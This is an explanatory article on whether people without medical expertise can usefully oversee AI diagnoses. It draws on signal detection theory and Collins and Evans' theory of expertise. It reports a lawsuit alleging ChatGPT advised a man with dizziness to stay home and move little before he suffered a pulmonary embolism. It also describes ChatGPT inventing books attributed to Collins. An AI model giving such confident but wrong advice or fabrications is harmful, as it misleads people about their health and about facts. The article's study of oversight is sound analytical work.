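# Can People Without Domain Expertise Oversee AI-Generated Diagnoses?

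## The question, and how to tell whether an overseer adds safety

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having a person watch what an AI system produces and step in when something looks wrong. The output may be a diagnosis, which is a claim about what is causing observed signs, such as a patient's symptoms or a crashing program's error messages. The overseer is whoever can accept, question, stop or pass on the diagnosis before anyone acts on it. This person is often a layperson, someone with no training or work experience in the field. Researchers and regulators disagree about whether oversight by a layperson makes the outcome safer.

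Scott Winters, a pastor in Florida, was in that position in 2025. *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters story published by ARY News, describes the lawsuit he filed against OpenAI in July 2026. Winters had recurrent dizzy spells, and he alleges that GPT-4o, a since-retired version of ChatGPT, recommended that he limit his movement and stay at home. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it answered that this was probably nothing dangerous. A day later he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and his doctors thought the lack of movement had probably caused it. These are Winters' allegations, and OpenAI's spokesperson replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, and that treating a chatbot as the only explanation for a person's medical decisions oversimplifies them.

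The situation in the case is common. ARY News cites an OpenAI figure that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health each day. Each of them has to decide what to do with the answer.

### Forming, evaluating and carrying a diagnosis

A person can be involved in a diagnosis in several ways, and forming it is the most demanding. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes how clinicians do this. They take a history, examine the patient and order tests, and as information comes in they generate hypotheses and revise how likely each one is. They often work from a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the problem, and narrow it as they learn more.

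Evaluating a diagnosis means judging whether it is right, which a person can do even if somebody else formed the diagnosis. In the corresponding step, which the National Academies call diagnostic verification, the clinician checks whether the leading candidate accounts for the signs and symptoms, whether it fits the patient's physiology and risk factors, and whether a single diagnosis is enough. Each of these checks draws on medical knowledge. For example, a person has to know what a strained muscle does and does not cause to see that "strained muscle" leaves a symptom unexplained.

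Carrying a diagnosis takes much less. A carrier can repeat it, perhaps fluently, to a spouse, a nurse or a colleague, but could not have formed it and cannot tell whether it is right. If a nurse asks why the pain could not come from a clot, the carrier can only repeat the AI's reasons.

Carrying an AI's suggestion to a medical test can still do some good. In OpenAI's *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026), Lauren Bannon entered months of symptoms and blood results into ChatGPT after an early diagnosis had not fitted. It suggested Hashimoto's disease, an autoimmune disorder of the thyroid, which led her to get an antibody test. The result was high, and the scans and biopsy that followed found thyroid cancer, a different disease from the one ChatGPT had named. Bannon did not have to know whether the suggestion was correct, because a laboratory and a biopsy could find out. This is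 OpenAI's own success story, so it doesn't show how often such things happen.

Carrying can also obscure what a person observed. The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted in Willison (2026), complains about bug reports that users have run through an AI before filing them with the software project Pi. Each report contains a problem that a person observed, but buries it under confident guesses at the root cause, most of them wrong. He would rather users send the command, what they expected, what happened, and the exact error. In effect, he wants the signs, which users are well placed to supply, without a diagnosis they can't vouch for.

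### Why a diagnosis is harder to check than a sum

A diagnosis is harder to check than a sum. Someone who doubts a sum can add the figures again. All the relevant information is on the page, only one answer is correct, and checking takes little more skill than doing the sum, but none of these conditions holds for a diagnosis.

Different illnesses can cause the same symptom. Breathlessness, for example, can come from an infected lung or a failing heart, and doctors at the patient's side often pick the wrong one. *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback* (Kästner, Lücker and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of patients whom emergency physicians treated in the German state of Brandenburg. Among patients whose main symptom was breathlessness, the physicians were right in 17 of the 53 cases where they suspected pneumonia and 50 of the 94 where they suspected acute heart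 failure. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*, a systematic review, describes patients who arrive with undifferentiated symptoms that change over time, and it links this uncertainty to physicians giving the same patient different diagnoses. An overseer who asks a second doctor may therefore not get a settled answer.

The correct diagnosis may also come late, reach only someone else, or never be established. *Emergency Medicine Resident Perceptions About the Need for Increased Training* cites an estimate that at least 37% of patients sent home from emergency departments are diagnosed with a symptom, such as chest pain, rather than a disease. Even when a hospital does establish the diagnosis, the people who made the early call may not hear of it. Kästner and colleagues surveyed 428 ambulance workers in Germany and found that 57.5% of emergency physicians learned at least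 occasionally how their patients' treatment continued, compared with 14.3% to 29.2% in the non-physician professions. People who never find out which calls were wrong cannot learn from them or compile a track record for an AI whose calls they pass along.

Clinicians don't wait until they are certain of a diagnosis to begin treatment. The National Academies note that they gather information until they have reduced the uncertainty enough to choose well what to do next. So the overseer usually has to judge whether a diagnosis is good enough to act on, which depends on what happens if it is wrong.

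Diagnoses of software faults are often easier to check. Anyone who can reproduce a crash can apply the proposed fix and see whether the crash stops. Even if it does, the diagnosis may be wrong, since a change can hide a fault without removing it. Some crashes also happen so rarely that not seeing one after the fix is weak evidence that it worked.

### What it means to add safety

An overseer can be attentive and formally in charge and still change nothing, so recent definitions focus on results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system. Similarly, the European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) says that effective oversight has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes and is more than a symbolic gesture.

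Here, an overseer adds safety if outcomes are better with the overseer than they would be if people simply acted on the AI's answer. Testing this requires comparing the person and AI together with the AI alone. A layperson with a good AI will nearly always diagnose better than a layperson without one, but that comparison measures what the AI adds to the person. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models the human alone, the AI alone, and the human with the AI's advice. In this model, if the AI keeps improving but people's use of its advice does not, the AI alone eventually does best.

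Adding an overseer can reduce safety. Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight can introduce errors and biases, and that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

An overseer who is less accurate than the AI can still improve on its diagnoses by using information the AI lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, 2023) describes a study of emergency-room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score, used alone to decide whom to admit, modestly outperformed the physicians. Yet the physicians reliably distinguished between patients with identical scores, so they must have been using information the score left out. Those physicians were experts, but a patient also knows things that nobody has typed into the chatbot.

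### A test for added safety

The overseer's job resembles that of a person listening for a faint tone: most of the time there is nothing there, and the difficulty is to react when there is and only then. Psychologists study such tasks with signal detection theory, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who watch for faulty AI output. Two numbers describe the overseer. The hit rate, h, is how often the overseer objects when the AI is wrong. The false-alarm rate, f, is how often the overseer objects when the AI is right. (Usage varies: *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts the acceptance of correct advice as a hit and the acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm.)

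A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of a memory test in which a participant answers "yes" to all 25 faces from an earlier list. Someone with no memory of the faces could get the same perfect score by always answering "yes". Similarly, an overseer who objects to every diagnosis catches every error but also objects to every correct diagnosis.

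The test that follows is this reference's own illustration. Suppose the AI is right with probability p. After an objection somebody settles on a final answer. If the AI was wrong, that answer is right with probability c₁, and if the AI was right, it is right with probability c₂. Where the overseer does not object, the AI's answer stands and nothing changes. Objections repair a share (1 − p) · h · c₁ of all cases, those in which the AI erred, the overseer objected and the final answer came out right. They spoil a share p · f · (1 − c₂), those in which the AI was right, the overseer objected anyway and the final answer came out wrong. The change in accuracy is the difference:

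gain = (1 − p) · h · c₁ − p · f · (1 − c₂)

The gain is positive only if

h/f > [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − c₂)/c₁]

The left side is the overseer's power to discriminate, meaning how many times more likely the overseer is to object when the AI is wrong than when it is right. On the right side, one factor reflects how rarely the AI errs, and the other reflects what happens after an objection.

Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and an overseer objects to half of its wrong diagnoses and a tenth of its right ones (p = 0.95, h = 0.5, f = 0.1). In 1,000 cases, the overseer objects to 25 of the 50 wrong diagnoses and 95 of the 950 right ones. The overseer is five times as likely to object to a wrong diagnosis as to a right one, but only about one objection in five is justified because right diagnoses are so much more common.

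Suppose the diagnosis is a yes or a no, and the overseer reverses the answer with each objection. Every justified objection then corrects an error and every unjustified one creates an error, so c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0. To improve accuracy, the ratio h/f would have to exceed 19, but it is 5, so accuracy falls from 95% to 88%. This is the most favorable case for an overseer who substitutes an answer, because with more than two possible diagnoses, rejecting the wrong one does not reveal the right one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that participants who rejected an AI's wrong suggestion then answered correctly only 28.9% of the time.

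An overseer escalates a doubtful diagnosis by sending it to an expert or for a further test instead of replacing it. If the same overseer sends the same 120 cases to an expert who is right 90% of the time, c₁ and c₂ are both 0.9, h/f need only exceed about 2.1, and accuracy rises to 96.3%.

The expert in this example is less accurate than the AI, so having the expert review all 1,000 cases would lower accuracy to 90%. Escalation still raises accuracy because the AI was right in only 95 of the 120 cases the overseer picked, or 79%. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove more generally that handing a set of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate on that set than the model is. They tested this on a system that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. According to the rule, a reviewer had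 to be more than about 93% accurate to improve the results, and in their measurements this threshold fell between 90% and 95%.

The bar rises with the quality of the AI:

| AI's accuracy | h/f needed if the overseer flips a yes/no answer | h/f needed if the overseer escalates to an expert who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 99 | 11 |

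Referring cases to this expert, even at random, would improve on an AI that is right 80% of the time, because the expert is more accurate. But if the AI is right 99% of the time, referring cases to the same expert helps only if the overseer is very good at picking out the AI's mistakes.

Too much caution can also lower accuracy. Wixted compares two imaginary participants, one with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, the other with 0.98 and 0.50. By the theory's standard measure, they are about equally good at telling the two kinds of item apart, but the second is much more willing to answer "yes". If they oversaw the 95% AI and sent the diagnoses they flagged to the same expert, the first would raise accuracy to 97.3%. The second would catch nearly every error but lower accuracy slightly, to 94.7%, because half of all the correct diagnoses would go to an expert who gets one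 in ten of them wrong.

Deference, the other extreme, means following the AI's answer whether it is right or wrong. An overseer who always defers never objects, so h, f and the gain are all zero. Accuracy is the same as the AI's alone, though other people may believe that somebody has checked. Deference can be sensible for a person who cannot improve on the AI's answers. But automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgment, also produces deference in people who might have done better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires overseers to stay aware of this bias.

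Most people are somewhere in between. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that, on questions where an AI had low confidence, participants adopted 77% of its right suggestions and 61% of its wrong ones. If every refusal counts as an objection, h = 0.39 and f = 0.23, a ratio of about 1.7. This is better than chance but well below the ratio needed to justify flipping a good AI's answers. It would be enough to justify escalation to the 90% expert as long as the AI was right less than about 94% of the time.

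### What the test assumes

The worked example assumes that the expert's errors are independent of the AI's, so the expert is right 90% of the time whether or not the AI is. In real cases, an obscure presentation can mislead both. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) argues that a second checker helps only to the extent that it fails on different cases, and proposes that hospitals count the cases both clinician and model get wrong before adopting a tool. In the paper's hypothetical audit, the clinician errs in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, they would coincide in 0.71% of cases, but the audit finds 1.5%, about twice as many. Such a clinician is right in 80% of the cases the model gets wrong (c₁) and 91% of those it gets right (c₂). With these figures, escalation still raises accuracy to 96.2%, so a moderate overlap reduces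 accuracy only slightly here. The gain disappears if c₁ drops below 0.38 while c₂ stays at 0.9. An expert who reads the AI's diagnosis before forming a view could come closer to that threshold than one who judges independently, so Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgment first.

The example ignores delay and the expert's time, but both matter in practice. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a condition for when a review is worth doing. Applied to the 120 escalated cases, the condition is met if the burden of each review, including delay and the expert's time, is no more than about 11% of the harm that a wrong diagnosis does. A phone call to a nurse will usually meet this condition, but an invasive test may not. For a patient with a clot in the lung, the delay alone could cause the harm that the review is meant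 to prevent.

Finally, some medical errors are much more harmful than others, but the calculation counts them all the same. Missing a pulmonary embolism is far worse than scanning a healthy person. If the errors an overseer removes are on average more than 3.8 times as harmful as the errors they add, even the overseer who flips answers does more good than harm, despite the fall to 88%. How suspicious an overseer should be therefore depends on how harmful each kind of error is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example in which the overseers were language models. Showing them a detailed record of how the work was done cut their missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. This trade breaks even only if a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

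### Three views of the non-expert overseer

People disagree about what values of h, f, c₁ and c₂ a layperson can bring about, though few dispute the arithmetic. One view is that a person who cannot evaluate a diagnosis adds no safety, because they are as likely to object to a correct diagnosis as to a wrong one. A rival view is that laypeople can judge the source instead of the diagnosis, using second-order evidence such as the AI's track record on similar cases, and so could object at the right moments without understanding the medicine. Others hold that oversight consists of several tasks and that laypeople can do some of them, such as supplying a fact the AI lacked or getting the case to someone who can evaluate it. The underlying question is what kinds of expertise there are and what each lets a person judge.

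## Kinds of expertise and what each lets a person judge

A sociologist starting to study physicists has no expertise in physics. After long contact with the physicists, the sociologist may be able to discuss their work with them, an ability that Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, call interactional expertise. Few sociologists go on to gain contributory expertise, the ability to do the work itself. Collins and Evans drew these distinctions from their own fieldwork as sociologists and use them to ask who should have a say in technical decisions. In their view, expertise is something a person really has or lacks, regardless of certificates.

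Their book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) adds three lower levels, which makes a ladder of five rungs. According to Perlman, in *The Value of Interactional Expertise*, people on a higher rung also have the knowledge of every rung below. For pulmonary embolism, the blood clot in the lungs that Scott Winters had, the rungs might look like this:

| Rung | What the person has | Example |
|---|---|---|
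| Beer-mat knowledge | A fact short enough to print on a beer mat | Someone who can say that a pulmonary embolism is a clot in the lungs |
| Popular understanding | The general idea, as a magazine explains it | Someone who knows that blood can clot in the legs of a person who stays still for long, and that the clot can travel to the lungs |
| Primary source knowledge | What the research papers say | Someone who has read studies of the blood test for clots |
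| Interactional expertise | Fluency in the field's language | An interpreter who has worked in a clot clinic for years and can discuss with its doctors why a patient needs a scan |
| Contributory expertise | The ability to do the work | A doctor who examines patients, orders the tests and makes the diagnosis |

Beer-mat knowledge by itself does not let anyone do much. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a set of reading notes on the book, compares it to knowing how a bishop moves, which does not make someone a chess player. Popular understanding is more useful where the science is settled. For example, it would be enough to make a person ask whether following advice to stay at home and move little could cause a clot. But it leaves out most exceptions, and a diagnosis often depends on whether the patient is one. Research papers cover exceptions, but someone who knows a field only from its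 papers may not know which papers people in the field take seriously.

Reading is enough for the three lower rungs. The upper two take long contact with practitioners, because they depend on tacit knowledge.

### Why reading is not enough

Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but have not put into words, and sometimes cannot. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of an early type of carbon dioxide laser. Scientists who built one from a circuit diagram would naturally stand its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. Those who had spent time with a group that had a working laser tended to copy the group's habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which mattered because a long lead resists sudden changes in current. Scientists could get the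 laser to work this way without knowing why the position was important, and the explanation was published only later.

Once somebody has written such knowledge down, others can read it. But people in an advancing field keep developing habits that nobody has written down yet, so its literature is always somewhat behind practice.

Knowing which papers to ignore is also largely tacit. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one of the physicists praised its text, equations and figures. They still decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the journal and the paper seemed to draw on one small circle of people, and the argument resembled attacks on relativity that physicists had long since stopped discussing. Some acknowledged that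 they might be missing an unknown Einstein. An outsider, seeing a professor, a journal and competent equations, would have had little reason to ignore the paper.

Thabo Mbeki was an outsider of this kind when he was president of South Africa. Martin Weinel, a colleague of Collins and Evans, wrote a study of the case, which Cardiff University's *Publications* summarises. Mbeki read some scientific papers on the toxicity of AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her child. He then barred public health services from using it for that purpose. Mainstream researchers accepted that the drug worked, and only a few mavericks held that its risks far outweighed its benefits. Weinel classifies Mbeki's knowledge as primary source knowledge. It let him present the mavericks' claims as a serious side in an ongoing debate. Weinel writes that this had tragic consequences for tens of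 thousands of babies.

Mbeki read real papers but lacked a sense of how other researchers regarded them. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, argue that a social scientist familiar with HIV research at the time could have told him that he was misrepresenting the consensus. They leave open whether he failed to realise that there was a consensus or refused to accept it, and if he refused, more expertise might not have changed his mind. The case does show that reading the literature does not prevent serious mistakes. A layperson who asks an AI for the studies behind its diagnosis, and reads them, has the same level of expertise as Mbeki had.

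### Talking without doing

Collins and Evans adapted the imitation game, the forerunner of the Turing test, to find out what a person can learn from talk alone. A judge questions two unseen people, one who has a certain ability and one who pretends to have it, and has to work out from their answers which is which. Collins explains in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) that committees often debate technical decisions, so he wanted to know whether it was possible to tell one kind of expert from another through conversation.

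In one experiment, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, and the judges could not tell them from people who did. In another, people pretended to have perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it, and the judges caught them. According to Cardiff University, the researchers' explanation is that colour-blind people have spent their whole lives among people who talk about colour, whereas few people have spent much time with anyone who has perfect pitch.

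The judges' success in the perfect-pitch experiment is important because it shows that the imitation game could expose people who had not learned to talk like those with the ability. A judge's failure to spot a pretender means little by itself, since a poor test would give the same result. In the late 1980s, Collins ran imitation games to show that women were better than men at detecting men who pretended to be women, but he found no difference. He and Evans later attributed this partly to a noisy design.

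A critic could object that most colour-blind people see some colours, so they are not relying on talk alone. A review of *Rethinking Expertise* in American Scientist (2008) also finds it strange to count normal colour vision as expertise. Tests with people who had been blind from a very early age are a harder test of whether talk is enough. Collins and Evans (2015) write in *Expertise Revisited I* that they began these tests in 2007 expecting to find the point where it no longer was, and were surprised not to find it.

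Collins also played the game himself, and after nearly a decade among gravitational-wave physicists, he passed as one of them. In Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, the judge is a real expert who questions a group that includes the sociologist. Some of the conditions favoured Collins. The organisers banned mathematical questions, left out personal ones and removed signs of individual style from the dialogues, so that the judges would concentrate on the substance of the answers.

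These results led Collins and Evans to propose the strong interactional hypothesis, a deliberately bold conjecture that a person who has learned a field only through its language can, in principle, become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that involves language alone. The hypothesis does not cover the ability to do the work. A colour-blind electrician may talk about red and green wires as well as anyone but be unable to pick out the red one. Fluent talk about diagnosis is therefore poor evidence that the speaker can diagnose.

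Collins and Evans also claim that an understanding gained through talk can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgments. If so, a person who could never make a diagnosis might still be able to evaluate one. The imitation games support this claim only indirectly, because they test whether judges can tell two speakers apart, not whether a speaker's judgments are correct.

A dispute between Collins and Barry Barish, then director of the gravitational-wave project LIGO, illustrates what such evaluation involves. In 2000 Barish argued that LIGO's new detectors, each 4 kilometres long, would be sensitive enough. He said a 40-metre prototype had already reduced unwanted noise to the required level, and the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the detector. It had not,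 although the large detectors would need it. Collins then asked whether the new arrangement could produce noise that had not appeared in the prototype. Barish replied that of course it could, but that this was technical noise, which hard work could remove, not a fundamental problem.

Collins had found an unstated assumption in an expert's argument, which is much of what evaluating a diagnosis requires. But he did not win the argument, and he concluded that the decision should stay with Barish, who had to take responsibility for it. Collins had also needed years among the physicists before he could ask the question.

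### Judging people who know more, or less

People often judge an expert instead of the expert's claim. Collins and Evans call this ability meta-expertise, and its everyday form needs no technical knowledge. A listener can ask whether a speaker seems honest, has made unreliable claims before, contradicts himself or stands to gain. This sometimes works well. In 2002 Collins and Evans pointed out that most people who follow the news know that cold fusion, a supposed way of producing nuclear energy at room temperature, came to nothing. Martin Fleischmann, who co-founded the field, knew far more about it but kept believing in it. The public was right because it had picked up what scientists in general had concluded.

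By 2016, though, Collins and colleagues considered judgments of an expert's demeanour too unreliable to count as a contribution to a technical debate. They rated local knowledge more highly. For example, people living near the Sellafield nuclear plant in Cumbria, in north-west England, doubted its official reassurances because they knew it had not been fully open in the past. The philosophers Alvin Goldman and Elizabeth Anderson have proposed more systematic criteria for judging a source.

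Demeanour is an especially poor guide to whether an AI is right. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, describes asking ChatGPT who he was. It listed six books as his. One had the wrong title and date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's books. The false entries were as well written as the true ones. Collins used a 2023 version of ChatGPT, but the difficulty would remain with a model that made far fewer mistakes. If right and wrong diagnoses sound equally confident, an overseer who goes by tone will object to both at the same rate, so the hit rate will be no higher than the false-alarm rate.

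It is easier to judge people who know less than oneself. Collins and colleagues call this downward discrimination. Their example is a protester who argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers in developing them. Anyone who knows a little science can see that this is wrong, because they only have to compare the claim with something they already know. When the person making the mistake knows more than the listener, the listener usually lacks the knowledge needed to make that comparison.

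Judging upward is therefore the weak case, and it is what a layperson usually has to do when overseeing an AI that is good at diagnosis. The AI will occasionally get something wrong that the layperson knows, such as what the patient felt or when, but most medical mistakes are about things the layperson doesn't know.

Non-experts cannot always judge a claim by seeing the outcome. In 1984, Britain's electricity board crashed a fast train into a type of flask it used to transport spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that if this did not convince them, nothing would. Other experts noticed that the test had left out the rails beyond the point of impact and the wheels of the flask's wagon, either of which might have made the damage worse. In the same year, American agencies crashed an airliner carrying a fuel that was supposed to reduce fires.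 The plane burned, and newspapers declared the fuel a failure, but experts pointed out that the crash had been more severe than intended and that a steel pylon had gone into an engine. In both cases, viewers saw what happened but did not know enough to say what it proved. A patient who feels better after following an AI's advice similarly may not know whether the advice helped, since many illnesses get better without treatment.

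Perlman argues that a person must already have expertise in a field to recognise interactional expertise in it, whether the test is an imitation game or an interesting conversation with practitioners. Laypeople therefore cannot tell for themselves who has it and have to rely on a person's association with recognised experts. The same would apply to a layperson trying to judge whether an AI has it.

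Some people bring expertise from another field. Directors of large physics projects have to make technical decisions about sciences in which they have never done research, and the scientists have to accept those decisions. One physicist complained to Collins that after two years his project manager still didn't really know what detecting gravitational waves involved. In their 2002 paper, Collins and Evans argue that such managers can do the job if they have done research in a related science, because they know from experience what it takes to contribute to a science. They call this referred expertise, by analogy with referred pain, which a person feels in one part of the body because of an injury in another.

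Collins and colleagues later separated two things these managers do. One is applying technical knowledge from the old field to the new one, such as from particle physics to gravitational waves, which works only if the manager has learned the language of the new field. The other is judging the scientists, a skill that carries over without any knowledge of the new science. An experienced manager knows that people who champion an approach tend to insist that theirs is simple and ready and that every rival will fail, and knows when to discount these claims.

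An experienced programmer who oversees a medical AI might draw a little on referred expertise. Years of debugging teach people that the first plausible cause is often wrong. That lesson could prompt the programmer to ask what else would explain the symptoms, but it would not help in judging the answer. The manager's skill in reading scientists may not transfer either, since it depends on knowing how people behave when they have a project to defend. Collins and Evans also insist that scientists have no more authority than other citizens outside their own specialty, so on their view a physicist would be a layperson about blood clots.

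### What an AI's explanation gives a carrier

A carrier, who can only pass a diagnosis on, may be on any of the three lower rungs. With AI, someone with beer-mat knowledge can now give a nurse a fluent account of why a clot is unlikely, using the right terms. Before AI, a person who could talk like that had usually spent a long time learning to.

Collins and Evans (2015) suggest checking whether someone has interactional expertise by asking whether they could pass an imitation game, how much time they have spent talking with specialists, and whether they know without being told which publications are credible. Someone who has only read an AI's explanation would fail all three checks. They have learned some of the vocabulary and perhaps gained a popular understanding of one case.

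A clear explanation can make people feel they have acquired more expertise than they have. Collins warned readers about this in the transcript of his argument with Barish, just after Barish had made his case for the large detectors. He wrote that readers who had followed the case so far should try to work out what to ask next, and that if they couldn't, they knew less than the clear exposition had made them feel. An AI's explanation can have the same effect. A patient may follow every step of an argument that a tender groin is probably harmless without thinking to ask whether the leg is swollen. A doctor would want to know, because a clot can cause both. The patient could ask the AI what a doctor would want to know, and might well get a good answer, but would then be relying on the AI to check itself.

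Longer use might teach people more, since a person who discussed an illness with an AI every day for years would get something closer to immersion. Whether that could produce interactional expertise depends partly on whether the AI has such expertise itself. Collins holds that immersion in language can replace practice, and he grants that language models come much closer to human learning than earlier AI did. But he argues that reading the internet is different from growing up in a community. Families and research groups limit what newcomers hear to what the group trusts, while the internet contains every opinion, so developers have to correct the model afterwards.

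Collins and Thorne add that specialists settle much of what they believe in small-group conversations, while language models have access only to what gets written down. This argument is strongest at the frontier of research and weak where a field has reached agreement and recorded it. When Collins and Thorne tested a panel of language models in 2025 on whether vaccines cause autism, every model answered no. Those answers reflected the consensus better than the views of many people who had read papers for themselves. Collins and Thorne credit this to the humans who wrote the texts and corrected the models, but the source of a correct answer matters little to an overseer.

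Much everyday diagnosis relies on settled knowledge of this kind, so a model may do it well without exposure to doctors' conversations. But Collins and Thorne found that when one answer to a question dominates the written record, a model may still give that answer after a small change to the question has made it wrong. A model might make the same mistake with a patient who differs from a textbook case in one crucial detail. They expect models to get each such example right once people have written about it, so a failure in one year's models is a poor guide to how the next year's will perform. A follow-up, *More problems of large language models* (2026), sorts the models' failures into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to where the models get their information.

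Even if an AI had full interactional expertise, it could not teach that expertise to someone in one explanation. Collins needed years of conversation with people who had it. This limit comes from the learner, so it will not disappear as AI improves.

### Objections to the classification

The philosopher Kathryn Plaisance and her colleague Eric Kennedy think that Collins and Evans set too high a standard for interactional expertise. They argue that few people could pass an imitation game as a physicist, and that the test excludes people with relevant knowledge, often from marginalised groups. They would return to the 2002 definition, which required only the ability to "interact interestingly" with practitioners. CoLab's *Interactional Expertise* likewise presents the concept as a way to legitimise scientifically relevant knowledge held by people who would not otherwise count as experts.

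Collins and Evans reply that they never required anyone to pass the game, only to consider where they would fail it. Their main worry is that a loose definition would let in people who only feel that they understand. They give the example of parents who saw symptoms of autism appear soon after their child had the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and concluded that the vaccine was the cause. These parents had an enormous stake in the question and strong views about it, but could not tell credible papers from the work of cranks.

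AI makes the wider definition harder to defend. Someone with an AI's explanation can already have an interesting conversation with a doctor about a diagnosis, so a carrier would count as an expert by that standard. Plaisance and Kennedy have a stronger case when they say that people without credentials often know something experts need. Collins and Evans agree, but think such people usually contribute a different expertise of their own.

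The standard example is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident contaminated the hills where their sheep grazed. Government scientists knew about radioactive materials but not much about hill farming. The farmers knew how the sheep behaved and how rainwater moved over the land, both of which affected how best to limit the harm, but the scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Many readers concluded that laypeople can have expertise, but Collins and Evans argue that the farmers were a small group of specialists, not laypeople, and had contributory expertise that no one had certified.

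Collins and Evans separate expertise from having a stake by imagining that London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have owned the sheep, but the farmers would still have been the experts on them. The farmers lacked the scientists' language, so either the scientists had to learn enough about sheep farming to understand what the farmers knew, or someone who could talk to both sides had to speak for the farmers. AIDS activists in San Francisco instead learned the language of clinical research themselves, which Collins and Evans consider important to their success in influencing drug trials. Steven Epstein, who studied the activists, thinks it mattered less than Collins and Evans suggest.

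A patient resembles the farmers in some ways and the parents in others. Patients know when a pain started, what makes it worse and whether they have taken their pills. People who divide oversight into separate tasks would have patients supply these facts. But observing the signs does not tell a person what caused them, and the parents were wrong to blame the vaccine even though they may have been right about when the symptoms appeared.

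The reviewer in American Scientist objects that the classification makes sense when one specialty is clearly relevant, but not when several compete. In lawsuits over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug suspected of causing birth defects, American judges had to decide how much weight to give to epidemiology, animal experiments and chemistry. They could not have settled this by knowing what kind of expertise each witness had. The reviewer adds that a patient cannot use the classification to work out which fields matter, which experts to trust or how much interactional expertise is enough.

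In response to such cases, Collins and colleagues introduced the term "target expertise" for the set of specialties that a decision needs. They would leave the choice of specialties to experts in the area, together with social scientists who understand how expertise works. A public inquiry could do this, but a patient at home with a chatbot can't. The patient's problem is also worse than the judges', because the relevant specialty depends on the diagnosis. Breathlessness may call for a heart specialist or a lung specialist, and someone who already knew which would have done much of the diagnosing. General practitioners and emergency doctors see patients before anyone knows what kind of illness they have, so a layperson who doubts an AI's diagnosis can go to one of them without choosing a specialty.

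## The view that a person who cannot evaluate a diagnosis adds no safety

A layperson who doubts an AI's diagnosis can take it to a general practitioner, but sceptics about lay oversight think that only luck would prompt the doubt. They reason that an overseer makes diagnoses safer by catching the wrong ones, which requires grounds for doubt that don't come from the AI, such as knowing what a blood clot does to a leg. A layperson whose medical knowledge of the case comes entirely from the AI has no such grounds, they argue, and so can only accept every diagnosis or object at random.

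Random objections could still help if they led to review by an expert who is better at diagnosis than the AI. But choosing cases by coin toss would work just as well, so the improvement would come from the expert.

Most people who developed this argument were writing about professionals, such as judges, police officers and doctors. Applying it to laypeople means assuming that if people with training can't catch a machine's errors, people without it can't either. That assumption holds only if the professionals fail because they lack knowledge, and some fail for other reasons.

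### Why overseers miss errors

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, most of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions made by an algorithm alone. Others call for officials to be free to overrule the algorithm. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the official can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and considers other information.

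Green concludes that the evidence supports none of these approaches. Adding a token human is enough to get around a ban on fully automated decisions. Letting people overrule an algorithm does little good, because they tend to do so in the wrong cases. In several parts of the United States, judges often overruled a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, and more people stayed in jail as a result. Police in London instead trusted a live facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations haven't solved the problem either, and in some studies they made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong.

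Green's explanation goes back to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An organisation buys a machine because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to check the machine. Green adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one. If that is true of diagnoses, anyone who can't form a diagnosis can't evaluate one either, and the sceptics are right that such a person adds no safety.

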